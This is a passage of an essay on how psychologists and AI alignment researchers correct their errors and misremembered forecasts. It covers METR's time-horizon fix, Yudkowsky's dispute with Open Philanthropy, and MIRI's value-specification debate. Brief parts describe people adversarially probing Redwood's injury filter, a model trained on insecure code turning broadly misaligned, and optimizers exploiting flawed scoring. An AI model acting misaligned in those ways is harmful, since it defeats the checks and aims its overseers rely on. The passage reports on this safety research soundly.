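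On 25 September 2016, Carney posted a statement online saying that she no longer believed the effects of power poses were real and that further research on them would be a waste of time, as Morris reported in *'Power Poses' Researcher Dana Carney Now Says Effects are "Undeniably" False* (2016). Besides citing the failed replications, she wrote that she and her coauthors had p-hacked. The behavioral scientist Uri Simonsohn said in an interview for NPR's *'Power Poses' Co-Author* (2016) that people had thought her original methods were normal at the time, but that an admission like hers was "very, very rare".

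Cuddy didn't join Carney. She told reporters that she was now agnostic about hormones but still confident that expansive postures make people feel more powerful. She had more to lose, including a book for which she reportedly received a $1 million advance. But her narrower claim had some support, and TED's *Amy Cuddy's "Your body language may shape who you are"*, a page of corrections to the talk, mentions studies that did find benefits. A coauthor's change of mind is evidence about a finding, but it doesn't settle whether the finding is true.

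### Thirteen statements

Carney's example led a group of psychologists to start the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) describe in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*. They invited psychologists to explain in writing why they no longer trusted something they had published. Each statement had to meet four conditions:

1. The study was an empirical report of a new finding.
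2. The author had lost confidence in its main result.
3. The main reason was a theoretical or methodological problem with the study's design or analysis.
4. The author took responsibility for the error.

The organizers excluded people who had lost confidence only because others had failed to replicate their work. They wanted the cases that would carry the most stigma, so they were asking authors to admit to being mistaken in Karnofsky's sense, not merely wrong.

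The first call for statements ran from December 2017 to July 2018 and produced statements about six studies. After posting a draft of their paper, the organizers reopened the call and received statements about seven more. The thirteen studies covered subjects including chess masters, pigeons and Swedish courts. Seven researchers described some form of p-hacking. Others had used the wrong statistical model or drawn conclusions their data couldn't support, and one found that a faulty timer in her software had produced the whole effect.

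Stefan Schmukle's statement shows how innocent p-hacking can feel. In 2007 he and his colleagues reported that the relative length of men's index and ring fingers correlated with how strongly the men associated themselves with their gender in a timed test. The p-value was 0.02, below the usual limit of 0.05. But the team had used two versions of the test, one with pictures and one with words, and had measured fingers both with a caliper and from scans. Of the four combinations, only pictures with scans gave a significant result, and Schmukle reported only that one.

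He had thought this choice made sense. Earlier research favored pictures, and two people had measured each scan, which should have made the scans more reliable. He now thinks the finding is very likely a false positive, because he should have corrected for the number of tests. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by that number:

0.02 × 4 = 0.08

After the correction, the result is no longer significant. The correction is rather strict when the tests overlap, as these did, but readers of the 2007 paper could not have made any correction because they didn't know about the other three results.

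### Many admirers, few volunteers

The project's website had about 4,700 page views, and public comments were overwhelmingly positive. But Rohrer (2021) recalls in *A self-correcting fallacy* that "barely anybody" submitted a statement, even after repeated requests.

To find out whether such losses of confidence were rare or merely private, the team ran an anonymous survey. They recruited 316 scientists through social media and mailing lists, many of them psychologists. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings. Within that group, 56% attributed the problem to a mistake or poor judgment by the researchers, and 28% took primary responsibility for it. Only 17% said that their loss of confidence was on the public record in any form. The others could give several reasons for their silence:

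| Reason for not disclosing | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| Might hurt coauthors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable venue | 25% |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% |
| Worried about how others would see it | 24% |

In one small survey, about 12% of all respondents, nearly 40 people, described a case that met the project's conditions. That is about three times as many people as ever submitted a statement. The sample wasn't representative, and some of these people may never have heard of the project. Still, Rohrer and colleagues reasonably conclude that hundreds or thousands of researchers could have contributed but didn't.

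Fetterman and Sassenberg's experiment suggests that colleagues will forgive researchers, but reassuring them of this would address only part of the problem, because worry about reputation came last. Some respondents, though, may have cited uncertainty because it is a more respectable excuse than fear. Where fear does matter, Rohrer sees a collective action problem. Admissions would be less risky if they were routine, but somebody has to go first. Publishing the statements together spared contributors from going first alone and gave each of them a publication.

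### How colleagues treated people who made errors

A later study suggests that the fear has some basis. For *Opening the black box of article retractions*, Kovacs, Varga and colleagues (2024) found about 5,000 papers that journals appeared to have retracted because of data-handling errors, and contacted their authors. They analyzed responses from 97 people who agreed that such errors were at least partly to blame. Of these, 47% gave the retraction the highest possible stress rating.

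Some researchers who asked to retract their own papers received support. One was pleasantly surprised when the journal was understanding and let the team resubmit a corrected paper. Others said their peers had called them self-saboteurs. Some swore never to ask for a retraction again, and one now tells students never to admit errors. Journals were also inconsistent, and some researchers lost a whole paper while others with similar errors only had to publish a correction.

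Fewer than 5% of the authors who received the email started the survey, so we can't use these accounts to estimate how common bad treatment is. But they show that a researcher's experience depends heavily on what the journal does, which is easier to change than human nature.

### What counts as an error in alignment?

Schmukle could identify his mistake because the three unreported correlations still existed. An experiment leaves data and a method that others can check, and a published paper that can be corrected. Much alignment writing consists of conceptual arguments or forecasts, which are harder to show to be wrong.

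Turner, for example, came to think that people were citing his power-seeking theorems for a conclusion the theorems don't support, but the proofs still hold, so an erratum would have nothing to correct. The Loss-of-Confidence Project would have excluded his paper because it didn't report an experiment. Uncertainty was the psychologists' most common reason for staying silent, and it is probably more common in alignment, where researchers may never find out whether an argument about superintelligence was sound. Alignment researchers could deal with this by asking for less than an admission of error. Someone who can't say that an argument is wrong may still be able to say that their credence in its conclusion has fallen from 60% to 30%, and explain why.

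Forecasts are an intermediate case. We will be able to measure how far off a dated, numerical prediction like Cotra's for time horizons was, but that won't tell us whether the method was good, because luck also affects accuracy. Forecasters can also adjust a model's inputs until it gives a date that feels right, which is very like p-hacking and would be hard for outsiders to detect.

Rebecca Willén, who contributed one of the thirteen statements, has proposed that authors add disclosure statements to their old papers describing how they really did the research, whether or not the conclusions were wrong. This would suit forecasts well, because a forecaster could disclose how many versions of a model they tried and which inputs they changed after seeing the result. A purely conceptual essay leaves less to disclose, because the argument is already on the page, but its author could still say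 which considerations they left out.

Empirical alignment research is much closer to psychology. For example, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write insecure code and observed troubling behavior unrelated to code. This is like giving people a treatment and measuring how they act. The paper appeared in Nature, which can publish corrections.

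Many machine learning papers appear at conferences instead. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, complain that the largest conferences have no process for attaching corrections and can't make authors withdraw a paper. One of their examples matters to alignment. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a formula for *best-of-n* sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a second model picks the one it scores highest. The formula measures how far this selection moves the output away from what the original model would have produced:

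distance = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

The researchers presented the formula as exact, but others later showed that it is only an upper bound. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to a question. Choosing the best of four identical answers changes nothing, so the true distance is zero, but the formula gives ln 4 − 0.75 ≈ 0.64. Later studies used the formula to investigate what happens when a system is optimized too strongly for the score another model gives it. Their conclusions may well still hold, because the formula is more accurate when a model has many possible answers. But Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked.

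They propose that conferences add a "refutations and critiques" track, where researchers could also criticize their own work. They chose this name over "reproducibility" because authors can describe a reproducible result misleadingly.

### Corrections attached to the original

A correction does little good if readers of the original never see it. In January 2018, a German newspaper cited a finding that people with noble-sounding surnames, such as Kaiser, were more likely to be managers. The researchers who reported it had helped overturn it in 2014, after Simonsohn reanalyzed an expanded version of their data. The journalist didn't know this, and when someone told her, she published a correction within a month.

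Alignment researchers can correct published claims more easily than psychologists can, because they can edit a forum post the same day. In 2022, Redwood Research corrected a post about its attempt to build a filter that would reliably catch any injury in a piece of fiction. The team had trained the filter on examples that people wrote to fool it. This doubled the time people needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes, but the team had hoped to eliminate failures altogether. After publishing an upbeat post about the project, the team wrote a second one saying that the first had been too positive in tone, and added a notice to the top of the original. The second post also quoted a gruesome sentence that the filter had missed. The first post had misled readers through its tone, and a journal would be unlikely to retract a paper for that.

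A more recent case involved TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models give truthful answers. In January 2025, Alex Turner reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) that a simple set of rules could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The test's creators accepted the criticism and released a new version. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that models performed very similarly on both versions, which suggests that the models hadn't been exploiting the flaw and that past results were probably valid. The creators still advised everyone to switch, because future models might exploit the flaw.

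The repair was incomplete. *Judging by the cover* reports that a basic statistical model can tell true from false answers in the test's two-choice format using only six superficial features, such as an answer's word count and whether it begins with a negation. Even so, the test's creators had responded well by acknowledging the weakness and then checking how much it had mattered.

### METR's mistake

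METR's correction in March 2026 affected more people, because so many forecasters rely on its time horizons. METR gives a model tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its success rate:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March, METR's calculation penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow and the strongest models' time horizons too long. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks. If β is 1, its time horizon is 8 hours. If the penalty reduces β to 0.8, the curve falls to 50% later, and the time horizon becomes about 11 hours.

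METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that fixing the mistake cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. On 5 March, Cotra cited METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which matches the corrected figure.

The METR researcher who wrote the post also asked what other reasonable choices would have done to the results. For Opus 4.6, they made a large difference:

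| Method | Time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the estimated length of tasks | 7 h 38 min |
| Without the tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Both changes | 5 h 20 min |

The researcher warned readers not to put much weight on the adjusted figures, which depend on a rough extrapolation. Even the lowest is just inside METR's published range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had the same kind of freedom as Schmukle, who chose among four correlations, but METR published the alternatives. Since most of them gave shorter time horizons for recent models, readers had some reason to think the headline figure was still too high.

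METR has adopted two other practices that reformers in psychology recommend. It gives its estimates version numbers, so when *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the first version, readers could tell which figures an older forecast had used. *Amending the literature through version control* argues for versioning scientific papers too, because an ordinary correction takes so many steps that authors are discouraged from making one. METR also treats corrections as work worth reporting. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists "a modelling error correction" alongside new research, whereas psychologists complain that time spent correcting old mistakes does nothing for their careers.

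METR has also tried to correct its readers' mistakes. In January, it published a note (METR, 2026) explaining that a time horizon isn't how long an AI can work by itself, because an AI usually finishes a task much faster than a person would.

### Could alignment hold its own call for statements?

The TruthfulQA team and METR took responsibility for their methods even though their main conclusions largely survived. This may be the most useful habit for alignment researchers to copy, because they can often find a flaw in a method long before anyone knows how a forecast or theory will turn out. Even a forecaster whose date proves right should disclose an error in the model behind it.

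A joint call for statements would be harder to transfer. LessWrong's Annual Review doesn't serve this purpose, because users mostly nominate posts they still value. The organizers of the Loss-of-Confidence Project wrote in an FAQ, quoted by Smithsonian magazine, that people in other fields were welcome to start similar projects. An alignment version would have to drop the first condition to include arguments and forecasts, and relax the second so that authors could report being less confident without disowning the work. It should keep the fourth, because otherwise authors could simply report that events had surprised them.

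The organizers would also have to expect few statements, since psychology is a far larger field than alignment and produced thirteen after a great deal of publicity. In a field this small, asking particular authors about particular papers would probably work better. One of the thirteen came about in roughly this way. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine had published their data and code with a paper on makeup and testosterone, and a colleague who wanted to use the data and code in a workshop noticed a problem with the statistical model. Jones and DeBruine checked for a couple of days, agreed, and asked the journal to retract the paper.

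## Do researchers' accounts of their past views match what they wrote?

Jones and DeBruine could check their old result because they had kept the data. People who describe what they used to believe about AI often have only their memory to rely on, and they tend to remember their beliefs as closer to what later happened than they really were.

### Misremembered forecasts

*Hindsight bias* is people's tendency, once they know an outcome, to remember having expected it more than they did. The review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) reports that more than 800 papers have dealt with it and that it affects young and old people around the world.

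*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; published in a journal in 1975) describes one of the first experiments on how people remember their own predictions. In 1972, shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and then the Soviet Union, the researchers asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probability of each of 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao or calling the visit a success. Some time after the trip, they unexpectedly asked the students to reproduce their original probabilities as accurately as they could. The students then marked which events they thought had happened.

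About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% among students who recalled their forecasts after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The tendency to remember too low a probability for events that hadn't happened was much weaker and could have been chance.

Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical remembered probabilities, in percentage points:

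event believed to have happened: 54 + 0.37 × original forecast

event believed not to have happened: 7 + 0.63 × original forecast

By these formulas, students who had given an event a 30% chance would typically remember saying about 65% if they thought it had happened and about 26% if they thought it hadn't. The formulas are rough because some of the data points behind them come from five or fewer judgments.

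Other students, who had made no forecasts, tried afterwards to work out what they would have said, and showed much the same bias. Writing down a forecast therefore seems to do little to help people remember it accurately, and helps only if someone looks it up.

The students were recalling quick guesses about diplomacy, and a researcher may have a much better memory of a view they defended for years. But alignment researchers often look back five or ten years instead of six months. Yudkowsky cited this experiment in his post *Hindsight bias*, where he told readers they have to write down their predictions in advance.

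### How to run an archive check

An archive check has five steps:

1. **State the remembered claim** precisely enough for a document to contradict it. "We took short timelines seriously" is too vague, but "our median in 2020 was 2050" can be wrong.
2. **Find dated texts** from before the outcome, in their original versions if possible. In the dispute over GPT-2, OpenAI's own announcement from 2019 was better evidence than anyone's memory of it.
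3. **Match the definitions.** A forecast of AGI doesn't contradict a forecast of some more demanding milestone.
4. **Separate public from private views, and people from organizations.** Someone may tell colleagues one thing and publish another, and a report may express only its author's opinion.
5. **Look for contrary evidence**, preferably by asking people who disagree and were there at the time.

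### Yudkowsky's claim about Open Philanthropy

On 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, in which he set out a central part of his account of effective altruism's record and invited the movement's members to refute it. He had been criticizing that record in private and felt guilty that they hadn't had a chance to answer.

He believed that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists at Oxford in particular, had expected AGI much too late and badly underestimated the risk of ruin. He also believed that these views had determined funding, and that their holders had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. His main examples were Cotra's 2020 report, with its median of about 2050, and Carlsmith's estimate that the risk was about 5%.

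Yudkowsky said he would change his mind about Open Philanthropy's past AI beliefs if someone showed that people with timelines shorter than 30 years, or estimates of ruin above 10%, had real power over substantial funding before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He would also accept evidence that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views, but not evidence that it had merely tolerated dissent. He explained in a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that ChatGPT had changed which opinions drew contemptuous looks, so later statements would be weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy had formed its earlier views.

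Few retrospectives say so clearly what evidence would refute them. But Yudkowsky had combined several claims, and they need separate verdicts.

### Oxford's saved forecasts

The claim about Oxford did worst. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord had organized an exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research center in Oxford. Participants drew curves showing how likely they thought AGI was by each date, without seeing one another's answers. Ord still had the results, and listed the medians:

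2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054, 2079

The middle of the list is 2034, which was 17 years away at the time. A median of 30 years or more would have meant 2047 or later, and only two of the eight people gave a date that late.

This evidence is unusually good because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it covers only eight people, not including Bostrom, in a single year, 2017. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, recalled a "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017", when a couple of leading safety researchers were arguing for five-year timelines. The forecast timelines may therefore have been shorter than usual.

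MacAskill remembered Ord's median as 15 years, when it was 17. The error is in the direction that hindsight bias would predict, but it is too small to prove anything. MacAskill also admitted that his own view of timelines had been wrong, but said that people shouldn't treat him as a stand-in for Oxford. Yudkowsky had named him as an example of "Oxford EA", so the admission supports Yudkowsky's claim about one prominent person. MacAskill didn't say what his forecast had been, so readers can't tell how wrong he was.

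The evidence on risk is less clear. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%. Yudkowsky's post describes the view he opposed as "utter AI ruin <10%" in one place and "10% or lower" in another. Ord's estimate fits the second description but not the first.

### What Open Philanthropy believed

Yudkowsky's description of Open Philanthropy's beliefs is better supported. The former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, who had some inside knowledge, agreed that a 30-year median and a 10% risk were a reasonable summary of Open Philanthropy's position around 2020. *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today*, Karnofsky's summary of the field, includes another Open Philanthropy report that gave transformative AI only a 20% chance by 2100. That fits Yudkowsky's recollection that when Open Philanthropy's leaders disagreed with Cotra, they tended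 to expect longer timelines.

Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI work, replied with a dated document. In November 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036. By the time of the dispute, he thought it more likely than not by about 2031. He accepted that his old timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change had been. This is his own distinction between being wrong and being mistaken, and the documents show only whether he was wrong.

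A single median also leaves out much of what Cotra wrote. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her report included an aggressive estimate with a median of 2040 and a conservative one with a median of 2090. Even her best guess gave an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

The researcher Matthew Barnett objected that Yudkowsky had used the wrong definition. Cotra wasn't forecasting AGI. She was forecasting AI that could speed up the world economy's growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. At 20% a year, the economy would double in four years:

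1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07

Barnett thought Cotra's 2050 median was still reasonable for such extreme growth, and his own was around 2045. He was right that nothing had falsified her forecast, and AGI could arrive years before that growth. But the definition of transformative AI isn't enough to defend her original date, because she had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, and Karnofsky had made a much larger change while still forecasting transformative AI.

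### Who controlled the money?

Several replies disputed that long timelines had controlled Open Philanthropy's grants. On the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one commenter cited a 2016 document in which Karnofsky gave AGI at least a 10% chance within 20 years. Karnofsky had written that this belief was an important reason for giving the cause such a high priority. He has since added that between 2016 and 2022 he spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left.

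A funder can have a late median and still direct its money at early dates. Suppose it gives AGI a 20% chance within 15 years and an 80% chance of coming later. It thinks a grant aimed at the early case would do five times as much good if that case came true, because few other people are preparing for it. The expected values are:

- grant aimed at early AGI: 0.2 × 5 = 1.0
- grant aimed at later AGI: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

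The funder should choose the first grant even though it expects AGI to come later. The commenter believed that Open Philanthropy had reasoned roughly this way, and that most of its AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described.

Yudkowsky had said in advance that conceding a 10% chance by 2036 was no defense. He compared it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will sink within a week, while someone else is trying to get the passengers into lifeboats. He also argued that money from funders who think disaster is distant and unlikely tends to pay for harmful papers. That argument is about whether the grants did any good, whereas his test had asked whether shorter timelines influenced them. The replies gave a real answer to that question, but an incomplete one, because the commenter admitted to having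 documented only some of it and nobody went through the grants one by one.

Another grant fits Yudkowsky's suspicions better. A commenter reported that Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, and had written that it chose the lowest figure partly to send a signal. So concern about appearances affected at least one grant, but this doesn't show that it affected anyone's timelines.

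There is less evidence about what was public at the time. An engineer who worked on Davidson's report confirmed that its basic model, which implied shorter timelines than Cotra's, existed by December 2021. The final version was nearly ready well before ChatGPT's release. Open Philanthropy therefore probably did not write the report in response to ChatGPT, but it published the report two months too late to pass Yudkowsky's test.

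A statement by Karnofsky about risk was nearly dismissed as evidence for the same reason. He had written that he had little sympathy for anyone confident that the odds of an AI takeover were below 10% or above 90%. Commenters at first dated this to December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. Then someone noticed that the December post was quoting one from August, and a commenter who had discounted the statement accepted it as decent evidence. It shows that Karnofsky, who was in charge of Open Philanthropy's AI work, publicly rejected confident estimates below 10% before the cutoff, but not that Open Philanthropy promoted a higher number.

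Yudkowsky's own evidence had problems with dates and figures too. He complained that Open Philanthropy had run a contest for critiques of its views and given all the prizes to people who argued for longer timelines or lower risk. A reader of *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* had a similar impression at the time. But the contest took place after ChatGPT, so it falls outside the period Yudkowsky had set for everyone else. He also said that a group of expert forecasters had given AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter looked up what seemed to be the source and found that the forecasters had given it at least 5%.

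### What the documents couldn't settle

A missing document can also mislead. One of Yudkowsky's critics, after searching Open Philanthropy's grants database and finding nothing, said that it probably hadn't paid for a set of AI forecasts commissioned by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt replied that it had, probably by sending the money directly to the forecasting company. The critic decided to trust such searches less.

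Some of the dispute is about motives, which are even harder to document. Yudkowsky thought that Open Philanthropy's staff were sincere but had unconsciously adopted views that suited their funders and friends. Even a complete set of emails might not reveal this, because people rarely write down that they are adopting a belief to fit in. An archive also couldn't show what would have happened to the field without Open Philanthropy's money.

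Researchers could keep better records of their private beliefs. After describing the confidential talk of 2018 about short timelines, a commenter wished that people would publish *hashes* of beliefs they can't reveal. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. Working out the text from a good hash is practically impossible, but if the author releases the text later, anyone can check that it produces the same code. The author should add some random characters to the text before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could test likely guesses such as "my median is 2030". Someone could still publish hashes of ten different forecasts and later reveal only the best one.

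### Were Yudkowsky's timelines any better?

Some readers thought that Yudkowsky should face the same check. One pointed to his 2017 bet with Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he also tweeted that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which the reader took to imply a median of late 2028. The reader guessed that Cotra's 2020 model implied about 2056 for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone, and reckoned that Yudkowsky would look better than Cotra only if such an AI arrived before 2037. The reader put the chance of that at 55%, so Yudkowsky was slightly ahead. After the revisions of November 2026, many forecasters would put him further ahead.

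But both statements were partly jokes, and treating them as median forecasts gives them more precision than Yudkowsky gave them. He replied that it was better to say "I don't know" than many wrong things. In his 2021 critique of Cotra's report, he had written that neither of them knew the date, but that if he had to name a direction, her timelines were too long.

Yudkowsky published his criticism before ChatGPT, and so far events have favored it. He can't claim to have made a better forecast, because he declined to give one. Karnofsky similarly noted that Yudkowsky's statements about short timelines tended to be vague. He gave more credit to Kokotajlo, who had disagreed with Karnofsky in specific terms.

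### Garfinkel's list

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at GovAI, had looked much further back. In June 2022, soon after Yudkowsky began saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk any more than to those of other smart people who had thought about it for a long time. He gave six examples:

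- In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected AI to take off suddenly from a small project with little computing power.
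- By the early 2010s he was treating the arguments for AI risk as close to decisive, though Garfinkel thought they had large gaps.
- In the mid-2010s he relied on *coherence arguments*, which try to predict how advanced AI will behave from mathematical rules for consistent choice.
- As far as Garfinkel knew, he had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

The first two examples are the strongest, because Garfinkel could quote dated predictions that had failed. They also complicate Yudkowsky's later complaint about other people's timelines, since his own were once far too short. The 2008 prediction has partly failed, because AI has needed enormous amounts of computation, but a rapid takeoff driven by AI research is still possible. The fourth and fifth examples depend on whether Garfinkel's criticisms of the arguments are right, which can't be settled by checking archived writing.

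The last example is fair if read narrowly. Yudkowsky disowned his early work, and in 2008 he wrote at length about his mistakes. But in those posts he mainly explains why he took so long to see that AI could be dangerous. He says much less about why his predicted dates were wrong or how far he should trust his later forecasts.

Garfinkel didn't fully read some of the texts he discussed, and he gave himself about a 50% chance of wanting to correct something. One of his summaries does go further than its source. He wrote that Yudkowsky, when pressed by Hanson, had suggested that the economy could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Garfinkel's footnote quotes the reply, which begins, "Twenty orders of magnitude in a week doesn't sound right". Yudkowsky then allowed for such growth only at the very end of the process, after an AI had developed nanotechnology.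 Even with that condition, the prediction was extreme, as Garfinkel says.

### Youth and selection

Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the prediction about nanotechnology, and some readers thought it was unfair to bring it up. Garfinkel mentioned Yudkowsky's age and gave three reasons for including the example: the prediction closely resembled Yudkowsky's current warning about AI, Yudkowsky had thought hard about the subject, and the belief had helped motivate MIRI's founding. These are good reasons to give the prediction some weight, but they are weaker as evidence about someone who had since spent two decades studying his own errors.

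The more serious problem was how Garfinkel chose his examples. He headed his list "some cherry-picked examples" and said that a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He thought this method was normally bad, but acceptable for someone whom many readers already revered and who often drew attention to his own successes. A biased list can show that someone has made several large mistakes, but not how often they are wrong or whether they are wrong more often than other people.

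Richard Ngo objected that almost anyone who made big claims early in a new field would have a record like this, and that people with cleaner records had mostly avoided such claims. He also thought hindsight bias made it hard for readers to see how much worse they would have done in Yudkowsky's position. Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker is different from having reliable credences, and that it matters a lot whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

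Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought readers should correct for this and still give his general outlook a lot of weight. He illustrated the effect with a project that would be valuable only if Yudkowsky's main claims were true. Suppose Yudkowsky gives them a 90% chance and everyone else gives them 10%. A reader halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and gives it 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 20%

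The project now looks about twice as valuable as it would on everyone else's estimate, which Ngo considered a small difference for such decisions. Another commenter replied that the gap can be far larger when comparing different projects. Preventing a deadly pandemic does almost nothing for humanity's long-term survival if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, but it keeps more than half its value if the risk from AI is below 50%.

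In replies to his critics, Garfinkel granted that a different title might have been better, but he thought he had made it fairly clear that the examples were selective. A fairer check would compare every dated forecast Yudkowsky made in a given period with other people's forecasts on the same questions. Garfinkel made a small part of that comparison in his footnotes, where he said he thought Hanson's side of the 2008 debate had held up better but noted that Hanson had also praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

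## Are critics right that AI risk advocates move the goalposts?

Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had made bad predictions and hadn't publicly taken them into account. Other critics go further and say that when a prediction fails, people who warn about AI claim to have meant something else all along.

*Goalpost shifting* means replacing the test a claim was supposed to pass, after the evidence is in, without saying so. Three conditions have to hold:

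1. Someone made a dated claim that implied a test.
2. Evidence arrived that bore on the test.
3. The person put a new test in its place without acknowledging the change.

This doesn't require dishonesty. Someone with hindsight bias can switch tests and sincerely believe they are still using the old one.

Two innocent things can look like moving the goalposts. If critics misread the original claim, its author may only be restating the old test, and the original text should show this. Or the author may openly say that the old test was a poor one, as Kokotajlo did in early 2026 when he lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. Readers could see both requirements and his reason for the change, so they could judge whether he was making excuses.

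### The dispute over human values

The best-documented dispute is about MIRI. In 2007 Yudkowsky published *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a story about a genie that grants wishes too literally. Someone trying to rescue their mother from a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its center, so the genie throws her out. The wish left out most of what the person cared about, such as her health, and a wish that included all of it would be extremely long.

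In October 2023, Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 had made this problem look much easier and that MIRI should say so. This is the same Matthew Barnett who later objected to Yudkowsky's reading of Cotra's report. His argument depends on separating three things:

- **Understanding.** The AI has an accurate idea of what people want.
- **Specification.** People have a usable function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
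- **Motivation.** The AI tries to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly.

Barnett believed MIRI had treated specification and motivation as two hard problems. He thought GPT-4 was on course to solve specification to a human standard, because it gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. Understanding human values isn't enough to solve specification, since an AI that understands them might still lie about them or say nothing.

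He began by warning that he was not accusing MIRI of having expected AIs to misunderstand human values. He also didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about people or that alignment was easy. In the comments on his post, he said that motivation seemed to be the hard part and that nobody had solved it.

Yudkowsky replied that at no time since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. The difficulty, he said, was getting the right things into its preferences, and MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about that. Soares quoted the abstract of his own paper on value learning as a sign that he wasn't suffering from hindsight bias. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, explained why motivation should be harder to get right than understanding. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because the AI makes worse predictions, but an AI with the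 wrong goals can predict just as well as one with the right goals.

Barnett protested that Yudkowsky and Soares were denying a claim he hadn't made. Soares apologized for making him repeat himself, but still found his argument hard to follow.

### What MIRI had written

Barnett's post and the replies to it quote enough of the old texts for an archive check.

| Text | On specification | On motivation |
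|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's story, 2007 | "You failed to ask for what you really wanted" | – |
| Soares's paper, 2016 | "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task" | A machine that understands its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended" |
| MIRI's technical agenda, 2017 | Writing out people's full intentions for a machine is "implausible if not impossible" | The system "must also somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue" the intended goals |
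| Soares's talk, 2017 | "the critical work is mostly in designing an effective value learning process" | The process that picks actions must also be "correctly hooked up" to the result |

In the 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett took it as a warning about badly specified instructions, which GPT-4 handles well. Bensinger replied that the example was meant to show how hard it is to define even a small task so that an AI can pursue it to the limit without doing serious harm, and had nothing to do with misunderstanding the word "fill".

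MIRI's claims only partly implied a test. Its researchers clearly wrote that specification was difficult, but they didn't say what would count as success. Barnett couldn't find a concise definition of the problem in MIRI's work. The closest was a 2017 page on Arbital, a website that hosted many explanations of alignment. It described an ideal function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory". A chatbot with an average person's moral judgment falls far short of that. Barnett thought this standard was unreasonably high, and he pointed out that Yudkowsky had said elsewhere that he was only asking for an AI that doesn't kill everyone.

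GPT-4 was relevant to the test because a reader of the 2007 story would hardly have expected a computer program to give sensible advice about rescuing someone's mother before anyone had built a superintelligence. Bensinger had already acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language so early, and he called this "an update to some of our models of AI".

How much GPT-4 helps is less clear, because a function can agree with people about ordinary cases and still fail when a powerful system searches for the outcome it rates highest. Suppose the function mistakenly rates one terrible plan in 10,000 above every good plan. A person choosing among 10 plans will rarely come across such a mistake:

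1 − 0.9999¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

A system that searches 100,000 plans almost certainly will:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

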